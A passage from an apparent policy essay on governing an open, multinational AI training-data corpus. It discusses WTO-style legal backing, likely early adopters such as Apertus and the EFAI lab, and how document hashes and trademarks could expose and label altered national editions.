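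### Borrowing force from a trade treaty

Codex food standards were voluntary until January 1995, when the World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health gave them legal weight. The agreement requires governments to base their food safety rules on international standards and names Codex as the source. A rule that conforms to a Codex standard is presumed to comply with the agreement, and a government that wants stricter protection needs a scientific justification. Governments could now bring a trade case, though Codex itself gained no power to punish anyone. In the beef hormone dispute, the WTO let the United States put tariffs on roughly $117 million of European goods a year, and Canada on roughly C$11 million.

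A digital trade agreement could do something similar for the corpus. Governments might agree to presume that a model meets their rules on training data if its developer used an unaltered release and documented everything it added. The developer could then prepare one set of documents for every market, which might persuade even a large company to use the corpus. A government that still wanted to keep the model out of its market would have to justify its decision.

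Enforcement would be much harder than with food. A laboratory can measure a hormone in beef, but nobody can reliably work out the mix of training data from a finished model. Most AI assistants also cross borders as services, and WTO rules give international standards less weight for services than for goods.

Legal force would also make the members' votes far more bitter. The close Codex vote on hormones came six months after the food agreement took effect, when losing the vote could mean losing a trade case. A country that dislikes a release of the corpus can now ignore it, which makes losing a vote easier to accept. The members should therefore seek treaty backing only for the corpus's documentation rules and leave use of the mixture voluntary.

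### The likely first users

Developers of publicly funded models are the most likely early users, because they want text of known origin and have little private data. According to Masanès, the signatories of the declaration on public web data, including Apertus, EuroLLM and OpenEuroLLM, regard such data as the foundation of public AI and say that its current owners could change the terms at any time.

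Apertus's developers already follow strict rules on training data. They trained it on about 15 trillion tokens of openly available text, and when a website had opted out of AI crawling, they removed its older pages too. OpenEuroLLM has close ties to an existing data supplier, since its coordinator, Jan Hajič, co-authored HPLT 3.0. The governing body would have to offer these projects something they can't already get, which again means text in languages that the web covers badly.

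Two larger projects are at an earlier stage. Masanès reports that the EU's Special Envoy for Industrial AI wants Europe to spend roughly €23 billion on a general-purpose model that would nearly match the world's best by late 2028. On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative with the European Commission. The initiative will create a research laboratory with public computing and private investment, according to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026).

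Private partners have promised the laboratory €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives the initial funding as more than €1 billion and the expected start as the second quarter of 2027. The laboratory is meant to study new designs such as models of the physical world, according to Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an AI-written news summary, so it may need less text than a company building a chatbot. But its founders could agree on a data policy before anyone trains a model, which would be much easier than changing one later.

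Such users would give the governing body credibility and published results, but not much reach. Most Swahili speakers who use an assistant will probably use one from a large foreign company. The corpus could still reach some of them indirectly, because other developers can build on an open model trained on it, and their models will inherit any lasting effects of that pretraining.

### Members that leave and copies that change

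A member that leaves loses its vote but can still use the text, because releases are free for everyone. The remaining members may reasonably ask why they should keep paying. Their fees give them a say in the next mixture, tests of their proposals and access to the secured servers, and the governing body should make sure these are worth the money.

A departing member may also publish its own version of the corpus. Suppose Country B leaves after losing the dispute over the war archive. It deletes the archive's 39,960 documents, adds 5 billion tokens of ministry news, and publishes the result as a "national edition" that companies in B must use. Checking the edition against the signed code for the original release reveals that it is different, but not how.

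Staff can find the changes if they also publish a hash of every document. At 32 bytes per hash, the list for a billion documents takes up 32 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Anyone could hash the documents in B's edition the same way and compare the two lists. The hash of a deleted document would be missing from B's list, and the hash of a new document would appear only there. A document with a single altered word would show up as one deletion and one addition.

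The governing body can't stop B from editing text that it is free to copy, but it can protect the corpus's name as a trademark. Mozilla did this with Firefox. In 2006 it objected to the Debian project's use of the name for a modified version of the browser, so Debian renamed its version Iceweasel and went on distributing it for ten years. B's edition and any company's remix should each have their own name and a public list of changes.

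A different name won't help developers in B, who have to use the national edition. It may not put off foreign developers either. If B keeps adding text in its language while the shared corpus has only what B contributed before it left, B's edition will soon be larger. A company that wants a fluent model may choose it despite knowing exactly what B removed. The governing body would then have to find other text in the language and pay for it without B's contribution to the budget.
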